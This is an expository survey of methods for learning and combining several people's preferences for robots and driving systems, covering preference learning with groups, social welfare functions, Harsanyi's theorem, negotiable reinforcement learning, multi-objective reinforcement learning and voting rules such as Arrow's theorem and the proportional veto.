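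The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and colleagues proved that rankings of four options can separate two groups. In a simulation with five reward functions, Myers and colleagues' method also did well with rankings of six options. It did about equally well when they set M, the number of reward functions to look for, to five or seven, and significantly worse only when they set it to one. That is reassuring, because the designer has to choose M in advance and will rarely know the right number.

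### Tests with a lander and a banana

Myers and colleagues tried the method on LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft, and on a real Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. They prepared 1,000 lander trajectories and 351 ways for the robot to shelve the banana, and asked for rankings of six at a time.

In the lander study, each of 24 participants ranked trajectories under an instruction either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. A random draw with odds of 60 to 40 set the instruction for each question, and the software had no access to the instruction. In the banana study, 26 people took part in pairs and followed their own preferences. For each question, a random draw with the same odds determined which of the two answered.

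Each lander participant, and each pair in the banana study, answered 15 questions chosen by the software, 15 random ones and 10 more for testing. In the lander study, the software learned as much from 9 or 10 answers to chosen questions as from 15 answers to random ones. In the banana study, choosing the questions reduced the number of answers needed by only about 10 per cent.

Myers and colleagues used the random questions to test whether two reward functions predicted people's rankings better than one. They built the single function crudely, by averaging the features of everyone's top choices. On the lander, where the experimenters had imposed opposite goals, the average log-likelihood of the test rankings was −5.9 with two reward functions and −8.2 with one (higher is better). Guessing among the 720 possible orders would score −6.6, so the single function did worse than guessing. With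 the banana, where people brought their own goals, the advantage of two functions was less clear. The scores were −4.7 and −5.2, a difference that chance could explain.

### Keeping each person's answers together

A company can still use pairwise comparisons if it records who gave each answer, because one person's answers are then linked, as they are in a ranking. Variational preference learning, a method from Poddar and colleagues, uses this link. One neural network, the encoder, turns a few of a person's answers into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises their taste. A second network predicts the reward of a situation from the situation and z. The networks learn which tastes exist by training on many people's answers, so a new user needs to answer only a few questions.

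Poddar and colleagues ran into the problem of scale described in the previous section. The learned rewards were far larger for some values of z than for others, which made it hard to train one policy for everybody. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to the others in the data. This put everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and improved the policies, but it still can't show that two people care equally.

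In the simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl where its owner wants it, the method completed the user's preferred task more often than a single reward function did. Poddar and colleagues also tested the method on language tasks. In one, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but not on the order of the middle two. On the disputed comparisons, the single reward function predicted 63 per cent of the choices and the new method predicted 100 per cent. In another, four users judged chatbot answers by different standards, and the single function predicted 53 per cent of the choices and the new method 61 per cent. The method still beat the single function when a quarter of the new user's answers were wrong. All these users were simulated because no large set of comparisons from people with known differences existed.

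### Learning from anonymous answers

Companies often discard respondents' names for privacy, and several methods try to work without them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use a procedure called lexicase selection to produce a set of candidate policies or reward functions. It starts with random candidates and puts all the recorded answers in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first answer, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any answer that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. The survivor goes into the next generation, and the software repeats this with new random orders to select more. It then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the selection on the changed candidates.

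When two answers conflict, the earlier one takes priority, so different orders favour different groups. Each surviving candidate is Pareto optimal among the candidates, meaning here that no other candidate agrees with all the same answers and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that if nobody makes mistakes, each group's ideal policy is Pareto optimal in this sense. But a Pareto optimal policy need not be any group's ideal, so the set may also contain policies that nobody wants.

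In a small grid world, half of the simulated people wanted the machine to reach its goal through the top door and half through the bottom door. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found a set of policies that included one for each group, while repeating ordinary training many times found a policy for only one group. In a test with a simulated robot arm, where one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed, the set also included good compromises. Somebody still has to choose a policy from the set, for example based on a few answers from the person it will serve.

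Kalra and colleagues, whose highway test the first section described, produce a policy for each user more directly. Their method, P3L, first turns every trajectory into a list of numbers. For each answer, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. One direction might correspond to speed. P3L keeps two opposite versions of each direction, here "faster" and "slower", and weights them by how well they predict a new user's answers. If "faster" gives those answers a typical probability of 0.8 and "slower" gives them 0.2, the user's reward is 0.8 × faster + 0.2 × slower, which is a moderate preference for speed.

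The table compares P3L with a single reward function and with variational preference learning (VPL), which needs a record of who gave each answer. The first four rows give the percentage of new choices predicted correctly. The last row gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot did the kitchen task its user wanted.

| Simulated test | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
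|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70 | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Arm with four targets | 55 | 52 | 94 | 93 |
| Humanoid robot | 76 | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| Kitchen with four tasks | 55 | 52 | 72 | 78 |
| Kitchen: task completed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 66 |

The anonymous version predicts choices well, but in the kitchen it rarely produces the right behaviour. A policy is optimised for the trajectory with the highest reward, so a reward function that ranks most pairs correctly can still lead to the wrong behaviour if it misidentifies the best option. However, P3L trains much faster. For the humanoid, the anonymous version took 14 seconds and VPL took five hours.

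The anonymous version probably learns less from the crowd than its description suggests. Principal component analysis depends on the squares and products of the differences, which stay the same if a person prefers B to A instead of A to B. The answers affect the directions only through the average difference, which is close to zero when opposite groups are equally large. The directions then mostly reflect how the trajectories vary, and nearly all the information about taste comes from the new user. This would explain how P3L can work with anonymous pairs, since it doesn't need to separate the groups in the crowd. The problem was also easier because each simulated user cared about only one objective.

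### What a crowd agrees on

Pooling answers does less harm where people agree. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that each person's reward consists of a personal part and a large shared penalty, K, for anything unsafe. If K is large enough, everybody prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. For trajectories of 10 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, two trajectories can differ by at most 20 in personal reward, so any K above 20 is large enough. Lin and Brown proved that, with such a K, a single reward function fitted to unlimited answers ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

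The same reward function also absorbs the tastes of the largest group. Lin and Brown proved that a group fixes the entire pooled ranking of T trajectories if its share of the answers exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T)

N is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between any two that people disagree about. The result follows from the Borda count. Within the group, the preferred trajectory in a disputed pair beats at least N + 1 more opponents than the other does. Among everyone else, the other can beat at most T − 1 more opponents, where T is the number of trajectories. With 10 trajectories and N = 2, a group that supplies more than 75 per cent of the answers decides the whole ranking. With N = 0, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, the highest it can be for 10 trajectories. Because the threshold is a share of answers rather than people, a few users who answer very often could take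 over the ranking.

Engineers may want to reuse a crowd's sense of safety for a new task. If they add the reward learned from the crowd's pooled answers to the new task's reward, they also add the majority's tastes. Lin and Brown instead use variational preference learning to train a range of skills, each of which suits someone in the crowd. A second policy then chooses among these skills to do the new task. Since every skill avoids what everyone considers unsafe, combinations of them should avoid it too.

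They tested this in six simulated environments and scaled the results so that a method with access to the true safety rule earned a reward of 1, and a method that ignored safety had a safety cost of 1. Their two versions earned rewards of 0.93 and 0.92, with safety costs of 0.03 and 0.02. Adding the rewards with equal weights earned 0.82, with a safety cost of 0.05. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill method's results changed by less than 0.02, while the results from adding rewards worsened by at least 0.1.

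Lin and Brown's method depends on people agreeing about what is unsafe, but the participants in one of Bıyık's driving studies did not always agree. A crowd can also agree on something that harms people outside it. If a carmaker asks only passengers, and they all accept passing cyclists closely, the method would carry that preference over to new tasks too.

### Several reward functions, one machine

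A separate reward function for each person doesn't determine what a shared robot should do. If two housemates want the banana on different shelves, the robot still has to choose a shelf.

The learned shares α don't determine how much say each person should get, because they measure only the proportion of answers that came from each taste. In the banana study, the shares depended on the 60 to 40 draw that decided who answered next, and answering more questions is no reason to give one housemate more say over the shelves. A compromise policy from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' set might please both housemates fairly well, but choosing one requires a social welfare function to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain.

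## What follows from adding, balancing or equalising people's rewards?

The simplest social welfare function, which economists call the utilitarian rule, adds up everyone's rewards and picks the option with the highest total. The maximin rule picks the option where the lowest individual reward is highest. The Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies the rewards and picks the option with the highest result. The table applies all three rules to the invented ratings for the car behind the cyclist.

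| What the car does | Passenger, cyclist, following driver | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 2, 10, 1 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| Pass slowly and wide | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |
| Pass at once and close | 10, 1, 10 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| Pull over | 1, 9, 9 | 19 | 1 | 81 |

The close pass has the highest total rating because, compared with the wide pass, the passenger and the following driver gain 9 points between them and the cyclist loses only 5. The wide pass is best under both maximin, with a lowest rating of 5, and the Nash product, with a product of 180.

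The Nash product depends on the proportional change in each person's rating rather than the change in points. Switching from the wide pass to the close one multiplies the passenger's rating by 1.67 and the following driver's by 2, but it divides the cyclist's by 6, so the product falls. A rating of 0 from anyone makes the product 0. Maximin protects the worst-off person even more strictly, sometimes leaving everyone else much worse off. It ranks an option that gives all three people 5.1 above one that gives two of them 10 and the third 5.

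### Whose points are worth more?

If the cyclist had used a scale from 0 to 20, all the cyclist's ratings would have doubled. The sums for the four options, in the order of the table, would be 23, 23, 22 and 28, so the car would pull over even though the cyclist's wishes were the same. The Nash product would double for every option, so the wide pass would still have the highest product.

Maximin still picks the wide pass here too, but other changes of unit can distort its choice. If the following driver had used a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest ratings would be 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 0.9, and maximin would pick the close pass.

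The Nash product has a different weakness: it depends on where each person's zero lies. Adding 2 to all the cyclist's ratings doesn't affect how the sum ranks the options, but it raises the product to 300 for the close pass and only 240 for the wide one. In bargaining theory, zero is what a person gets if the parties fail to agree, but strangers on a road have no obvious equivalent. If waiting behind the cyclist counts as zero, the cyclist loses from every alternative, so there is no bargain that all three would accept.

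People's choices between trajectories don't reveal the units or the zero of their rewards, so learned rewards lack information needed to add, balance or equalise them. The data don't show, for example, whether one point for the cyclist matters as much as one point for the passenger, which economists and philosophers call the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's reward function doesn't change which policy is best for that person but can change which is best for the group.

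One experiment used a simulated inspector who could visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses and lost points when an incident happened there. The researchers multiplied each person's losses by a different random factor. Adding people's rewards produced the highest total, but it did so by almost ignoring one person.

To measure fairness, Alamdari and colleagues rescaled each person's result to run from 0 to 1 and took the geometric mean. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the mean was 0.05 under the sum, 0.22 under maximin and 0.54 under the best methods that ignore scale, such as a version of the Borda count. Maximin probably did badly because all the rewards were losses, so the people with the largest factors looked worst off and got help first. This measure assumes that the factors mean nothing, but if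 they reflected how much people cared, favouring the people with large factors might be right.

A common remedy is to rescale each person's rewards before combining them:

new reward = (old reward − worst) / (best − worst)

Everyone's worst option then scores 0 and their best scores 1, so it no longer matters whether the cyclist rated the options out of 10 or out of 20. In the table, all three people's ratings already run from 1 to 10, so the close pass still has the highest total, with 2 points against 1.78 for pulling over.

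Rescaling treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally important for everyone, though it may be a few minutes' delay for the passenger and the fear of being knocked down for the cyclist. Someone who hardly minds counts as much as anyone else, so rescaling doesn't measure how much people care, but a designer can defend it as a way of giving them an equal say.

The result also depends on which options the software considers. Suppose it also considers stopping in the lane, which the passenger and the following driver would both rate −8 and the cyclist 10. The car would never choose this option, but including it doubles the range of the passenger's and driver's ratings, so rescaling halves the differences between their other ratings. The rescaled sums become 2 for the close pass and 2.33 for pulling over, so the car now pulls over.

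### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding people's rewards is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles, or options whose outcomes have known probabilities, consistently in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's sense: the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some reward function. He assumed the same of society, or here the machine. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the machine.

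The machine must therefore maximise a weighted sum of the people's rewards. If it must also favour any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, it can give everyone a positive weight.

Maximin violates the second premise. Suppose a robot has time to clean only one of two housemates' rooms, and each housemate's reward is 10 if their own room is clean and 0 if it is dirty. Whichever room the robot cleans, the lower of the two rewards is 0, so a consistent machine would also score a coin flip between the rooms at 0. But the flip gives each housemate an expected reward of 5, so maximin scores it at 5 when applied to expected rewards.

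The main objection is that the second premise rules out a reasonable concern for fairness. With equal weights, the sum is 10 for cleaning either room and 10 for flipping a coin to choose between them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may reasonably prefer the flip, because it gives both people a chance. Defenders of the premise can reply that a robot that flips a coin for fairness would have the same reason to flip again once it lands. Diamond's supporters can answer that the fair chance the loser already had should count. The dispute matters for a robot that cleans every evening, because adding up each evening's rewards scores taking turns no higher than always cleaning the same room.

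The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. With weights of 1 for the passenger and the cyclist and 0.1 for the following driver, the wide pass has the highest weighted sum, at 12.5 points. Doubling the cyclist's weight has the same effect as doubling all the cyclist's rewards, so anyone who uses the theorem still has to decide how one person's rewards compare with another's.

### When people disagree about the facts

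Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied a machine serving people who disagree about them. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

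If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead agree beforehand that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each believes they have a 90% chance of winning this bet, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers it to splitting the cake.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice has weight r and Bob 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour. For any r between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake.

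Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived the rule that a Pareto optimal policy must follow instead. The machine uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and it adjusts the weights as it observes the world:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the principal's beliefs gave to the observations so far

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets it all. If they had shared beliefs, their weights would have stayed equal, and the rule would have reduced to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

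*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. When every move worked, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and the robot turned towards goal 1.

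In a second run, the robot slipped on its first move. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero permanently. This harshly penalises overconfidence, and people who state their beliefs as certainties are at greater risk. Desai and colleagues also note that a principal who sees they are losing the bet may want to end the cooperation.

Critch and Russell's result is correct given its definition of Pareto optimality, which uses each person's own expectations before the machine acts. But Alice and Bob accept the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong, and one of them ends up with nothing. The rule also gives people who predict better more influence over unrelated matters. If a passenger forecasts traffic better than a cyclist does, the passenger's wishes about clearance would gain weight too. Two owners of a robot might knowingly agree to such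 a rule, but the cyclist has not agreed to it.

### Keeping the rewards apart

In ordinary reinforcement learning, software finds a policy by trial and error, guided by one reward at each step. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the software a separate reward for each objective or person and leaves the trade-off between them until later. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that can't be changed to increase one of these rewards overall without reducing another. Most methods pick a policy by training the software to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards.

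Maximising a weighted sum of rewards can't select every Pareto-optimal policy. Suppose three policies give two people rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is Pareto optimal, but with weights that sum to 1 it always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Maximin and the Nash product would both choose the third policy from these three. Critch and Russell avoid the problem by letting the machine choose between policies at random, since a coin flip between the first two gives each person 5 on average. A car that did this would sometimes pass a cyclist closely and sometimes wait, and the better average would do little for a cyclist it passed closely.

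*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combined this approach with reward learning. The method learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's moves from those of a policy, while training the policy to make moves that the network classifies as the expert's. The reward function comes from the network. The method then divides each reward function by the size of the total score earned by the policy imitating that expert, which stops one expert's large numbers from dominating the next step.

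The software then searches for weights on these reward functions. It starts with a wide range of possible weights, trains a policy on their average, and has an expert choose between two trajectories. It updates the probabilities of the weights with the Bradley–Terry model and Bayes' rule, then repeats the cycle. The result is one policy, so there is no need to compute and search the whole frontier.

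Peschl and colleagues first tested MORAL on a small grid representing a burning room. The software could spend its 75 steps escorting six lost people or standing at a fire extinguisher. It had a written reward for using the extinguisher and learned about rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. The simulated expert always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 answers from the expert, the policy saved 5.8 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward function from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only about 12 steps there. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the written reward, so comparing only the number of answers overstates MORAL's advantage.

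In the second test, which had conflicting norms, the software had 50 steps on a larger grid to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. One set of demonstrations showed helping and the other showed cleaning, but both avoided stepping on vases. The simulated expert asked for various ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning, and after 25 answers most of the policies came close to the requested ratio. Policies that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the written reward for deliveries didn't cover vases.

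Peschl and colleagues then dropped the delivery reward and gave 25 answers that all favoured breaking more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned reward functions penalised breaking them, and a positively weighted sum of two penalties is still a penalty. A norm that all the demonstrators share can therefore persist even when the weights are chosen to undermine it, but a shared mistake can persist in the same way. This protection is lost if even one of the reward functions favours the harm.

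Software produced all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. When Peschl and colleagues made 10 per cent of the answers random, the policies matched the requested ratios much less well, which is a concern for use with real people. The method also relies on a single expert to make the final trade-off between the values that several people teach the robot.

### A car with adjustable weights

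Designers can also let the car's user set the weights. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in the CARLA driving simulator to take four weights as input, along with its camera images. The weights are for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, which here means hard acceleration and sharp turning. During training, the weights changed at random from one drive to the next, so a single policy learned to drive in many styles. A user can change the weights during a trip without retraining the car.

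At a T-junction, the car reached about 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 metres per second with all the weight on comfort. In a test of 480 drives, more weight on speed significantly raised the average speed. More weight on comfort lowered speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), while more weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk.

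The car still drove poorly. On average it completed 57 per cent of its route, and its driving score, which also counts collisions and other infractions, was 42 per cent. It ignored traffic lights, which the researchers had left out of the task. The experiment shows that weights can change a car's style while it drives, but this has not yet been shown in a car that drives well.

The choice of objectives matters as much as the weights. All four styles describe the ride or the energy it uses. Only a fixed core reward accounts for other road users, by penalising collisions and encouraging braking in hazardous situations. No setting makes the car leave a cyclist more room than safety requires, because no objective covers the cyclist's comfort.

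### Shared values with different weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to learn the objectives and their weights from a population. They assume that people largely agree on what a value such as safety means but differ in how much it matters to them. Each person compares pairs of trajectories once for each value, to say which trajectory respects it more, and once to say which they prefer overall.

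The software uses the answers about values to learn one list of reward functions for everyone. It uses the overall preferences to sort people into groups, each with its own weights. It alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers and improving the reward functions and weights. As it learns, it tries out policies for the groups and asks people about the resulting trajectories.

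This makes people easier to compare, because everyone's weights apply to the same measure of safety. But it doesn't settle how much each person's wishes should count, because making everyone's weights add up to 1 is also just a convention.

One test used a simulated car that had to reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumpy ground. The 28 simulated people had 14 different sets of weights, and the software sorted them into four to six groups. Using these groups, it predicted 91 per cent of people's overall preferences in new comparisons, against 89 per cent for an earlier method that wasn't designed to find groups. The improvement was larger for judgements of what counts as safe, from 75 to 88 per cent. In a second test, with simulated firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto optimal, though most came close. Sometimes two groups with different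 weights had the same policy.

The simulated people all shared the same idea of each value, so the tests couldn't check the central assumption that real people do too. That assumption may well fail between people inside and outside a car. A passenger and a cyclist can disagree about whether the same pass was safe, as well as about how much safety matters.

### Who sets the weights?

When the weights are adjustable, somebody has to choose the trade-off. In Surmann and colleagues' car, the user chooses it, and the user usually has the most to gain from a fast trip. A manufacturer could limit the range of the weights, or a regulator could fix some of them, but either would then be deciding what is fair.

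*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) simulates a traffic light at a crossroads, where the people affected set the weights. When the software's only goal was to minimise stops, it kept the light green for one road and red for the other forever. Cars on the red road stopped only once, which minimised the total, but those drivers never got through.

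In Korecki and colleagues' alternative, a separate network estimates how good each action is for each objective. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for the objective they want the light to pursue for everyone. The proportional rule weights each objective by its share of the votes. Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for less waiting, and keeping the light as it is scores 0.7 for stops and 0.1 for waiting. Its total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. If switching scores 0.3 and 0.9, its total is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the light switches. If the majority's objective took all the weight, the light would stay as it was. They report better overall performance on speeds, stops and waits.

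The votes don't remove the problem of units, because an objective with larger numbers can still have more influence than its votes justify. Before combining the objectives, the software rescales each network's estimates with a formula based on exponentials, so that they add up to 1. Estimates of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27, but doubling them to 2 and 0 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Only drivers on the roads leading into the junction can vote, so a pedestrian waiting to cross has no say in how long the light stays green.

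## Can people vote on how a robot behaves?

In the previous section, doubling the cyclist's ratings changed which option had the highest total. It doesn't change the cyclist's ranking of the options, so a rule that uses only rankings gives the same answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a group decision could use only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes his view that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's.

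The ratings for the car behind the cyclist give these rankings, from best to worst:

- Passenger: close pass, wide pass, wait, pull over
- Cyclist: wait, pull over, wide pass, close pass
- Following driver: close pass, pull over, wide pass, wait

The table scores the options under four voting rules.

| Rule | Wait | Wide pass | Close pass | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: 1 point for each first place | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
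| Borda count: 3, 2, 1 or 0 points by place | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Approval: 1 point for each rating of 5 or more | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Veto rule: 1 point for each place except last | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Plurality and the Borda count pick the close pass, which two of the three people rank first. Approval and the veto rule pick the wide pass, which nobody ranks first or last. However, approval in this form still depends on the ratings. If the following driver had rated the wide pass 4, three options would tie at two points. People could mark the acceptable options themselves, but some people are easier to satisfy than others.

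Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, worked out how many points each place in a voter's ranking should earn to best serve the social welfare functions of the previous section. They assume that each person's rewards are independent random draws from a distribution that favours no option in advance. To maximise the expected sum of rewards, each place should then earn the average reward of an option ranked there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages for four options are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which are equally spaced, like Borda points.

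To maximize the Nash product in a large group, the points should be the average logarithms of the rewards, which rescale to 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0. With these points, the close pass beats the wide pass by only 2 to 1.91. To maximize the lowest reward, the veto rule's points are best. Real road users don't fit the assumption of independence very well, since the same cyclist holds up both the passenger and the following driver.

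### What Arrow proved

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
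- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all five of his fairness conditions when there are more than two options. The next section covers a related theorem by Allan Gibbard about people who misreport their preferences.

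Majority voting can fail to rank the options from best to worst. Suppose three housemates are deciding when a robot should vacuum. One ranks the times as morning, afternoon, evening, another as afternoon, evening, morning, and the third as evening, morning, afternoon. Two of them prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. Whichever time the robot picks, a majority would prefer another.

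The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails independence. In the table, it ranks the close pass above the wide pass by 6 points to 4. Suppose the cyclist now likes the wide pass best, and the following driver now prefers it to pulling over. The wide pass then wins by 7 to 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two passes is better.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a weaker condition that the Borda count does meet. It allows the comparison between two options to depend also on how many others each person ranks between them. That seems reasonable, because this number gives some indication of how far apart the two are for that person. But, as with pooled comparisons, whoever draws up the list of options gains influence.

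Another option is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every combination of rankings. If the only question is how much room to leave a cyclist, each person probably has a favourite gap and likes other gaps less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when all voters have single-peaked preferences and their number is odd, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

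If the passenger and the following driver want a gap of one metre and the cyclist wants two, the median is one metre, so choosing the median does nothing to protect the cyclist. This method also doesn't work for the four options in the table, because the three people's preferences aren't single-peaked. If they were, only the options at the two ends of the line could be anyone's last choice, but these people have three different last choices.

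### A veto in proportion to numbers

Under majority voting, two people who agree can always outvote a third, however badly the third comes off. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto principle, under which any x per cent of the people can rule out x per cent of the options. Ianovski and Kondratev's *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) gives the exact number. With n people and m options, a group of k people can veto

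⌈m × k / n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. A group blocks an option if there is a set of options that all its members prefer to it, and the group has enough vetoes to rule out everything outside that set. The proportional veto core contains every option that no group blocks. Moulin proved that it is never empty.

With four options and three people, one person can veto one option, two people can veto two, and all three together can veto three. Each person can therefore block their last choice, which removes pulling over, the close pass and waiting. Only the wide pass is left in the core. To block it, one person would have to prefer all three other options to it, two people would have to agree on two better options, or all three would have to agree on one. The most any two people agree on is one better option.

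The members of a group have to prefer the same options. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that a version without this requirement can leave no options. That would happen here, because the cyclist and the following driver each prefer two options to the wide pass, though not the same two.

The result of the veto also depends on how engineers divide the car's possible actions into options. Suppose they replace the close pass with three versions that leave gaps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The passenger and the following driver prefer all three to anything else, and like the smallest gap best. There are now six options, but the cyclist can still veto only one, so they block only the 0.9-metre pass. The other two people can together veto three options, enough to block the wide pass in favour of the three close ones. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the core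 now contains only the 1.0-metre and 1.1-metre passes.

### Ranking more policies than anyone could list

A policy tells a robot what to do in every state it might meet, so there are too many policies to put on a ballot. In the previous section's simulated inspection of five warehouses, each warehouse could be normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. With six possible actions in each state, there are 6²⁴³ policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹, not counting those that choose actions at random. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volumes instead of counting policies.

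They describe a policy by how often, in the long run, it takes each action in each state. These frequencies add up to 1, and they have to be consistent, since the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it. All the possible lists of frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, called the state-action occupancy polytope, and each policy corresponds to a point in it. A person's average reward is

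average reward = sum, over all states and actions, of frequency × reward

Because this is a weighted sum, a flat cut through the policy's point separates the policies the person likes less from those they like more. The policy's rank for that person is the share of the volume on the side they like less. Doubling all the person's rewards, or adding 100 to each, does not move the cut.

For example, suppose three housemates share a companion robot, and each wants it in their own room for as much of the day as possible. If moving between rooms takes no time, a policy is three shares of the day that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle. A housemate who gets a share s of the day prefers that policy to a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of all policies. They prefer a policy that gives them a third of the day to 56 per cent of policies, and one that gives them half the day to 75 per cent.

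The veto core works much as before with volumes in place of counts. Each housemate can block the third of policies they like least, and so gets at least 18 per cent of the day. Any two housemates can block a policy that gives the third housemate more than 58 per cent.

Quantile fairness measures how highly a policy ranks with the person who likes it least. A policy is q-quantile fair if every person ranks it above at least a share q of all policies. In the example, equal shares of the day give the highest possible q, 56 per cent.

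Alamdari and colleagues proved that in any problem of this kind, with any number of people, some policy has a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at that point doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the team's max-quantile method searches for the policy with the highest q.

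Volumetric approval gives a policy one point for each person who ranks it above at least a share α of all policies. When three housemates share a robot and each wants as much of its day as possible, an α of 75 per cent means that each approves only of policies that give them at least half the day. The winning policy then splits the day between two housemates and leaves the third with nothing. If α is 100 per cent, the rule becomes plurality, and one housemate gets the robot all day. The volumetric Borda count scores a policy by adding up the share of policies that each person ranks below it. Equal shares win with a score of 1.67, compared with 1.5 for splitting the day between two housemates and 1 for giving it all to one.

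Volumes, like the number of options, depend on how engineers set up the model. If the model lists two places where the robot can stand in the first housemate's room, but only one in each of the other rooms, policies that favour the first housemate take up more of the volume. The max-quantile policy then gives that housemate about 53 per cent of the day instead of 33, and the others about 23 per cent each. Anyone who uses these rules therefore has to justify the model as well as the rule.

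### What the rules cost and how they perform

To find a policy in the veto core, each person in turn cuts away the part of the remaining polytope that they like least, up to almost 1/n of the original volume. This is fast if the software can estimate volumes well, and so is the search for the max-quantile policy. Each method can leave many policies to choose from, and Alamdari and colleagues then take the one with the highest total reward. Adding up rewards means comparing them between people, which the researchers wanted to avoid, but they do this only among policies that already guarantee everyone a minimum.

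The voting rules are harder to compute. Plurality is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and no fast algorithm can even approximate it well unless P = NP. Approval is easy for α up to 37 per cent, because some policy then satisfies everyone, but it is NP-hard above 87.5 per cent. It is not known how hard the Borda count is to compute.

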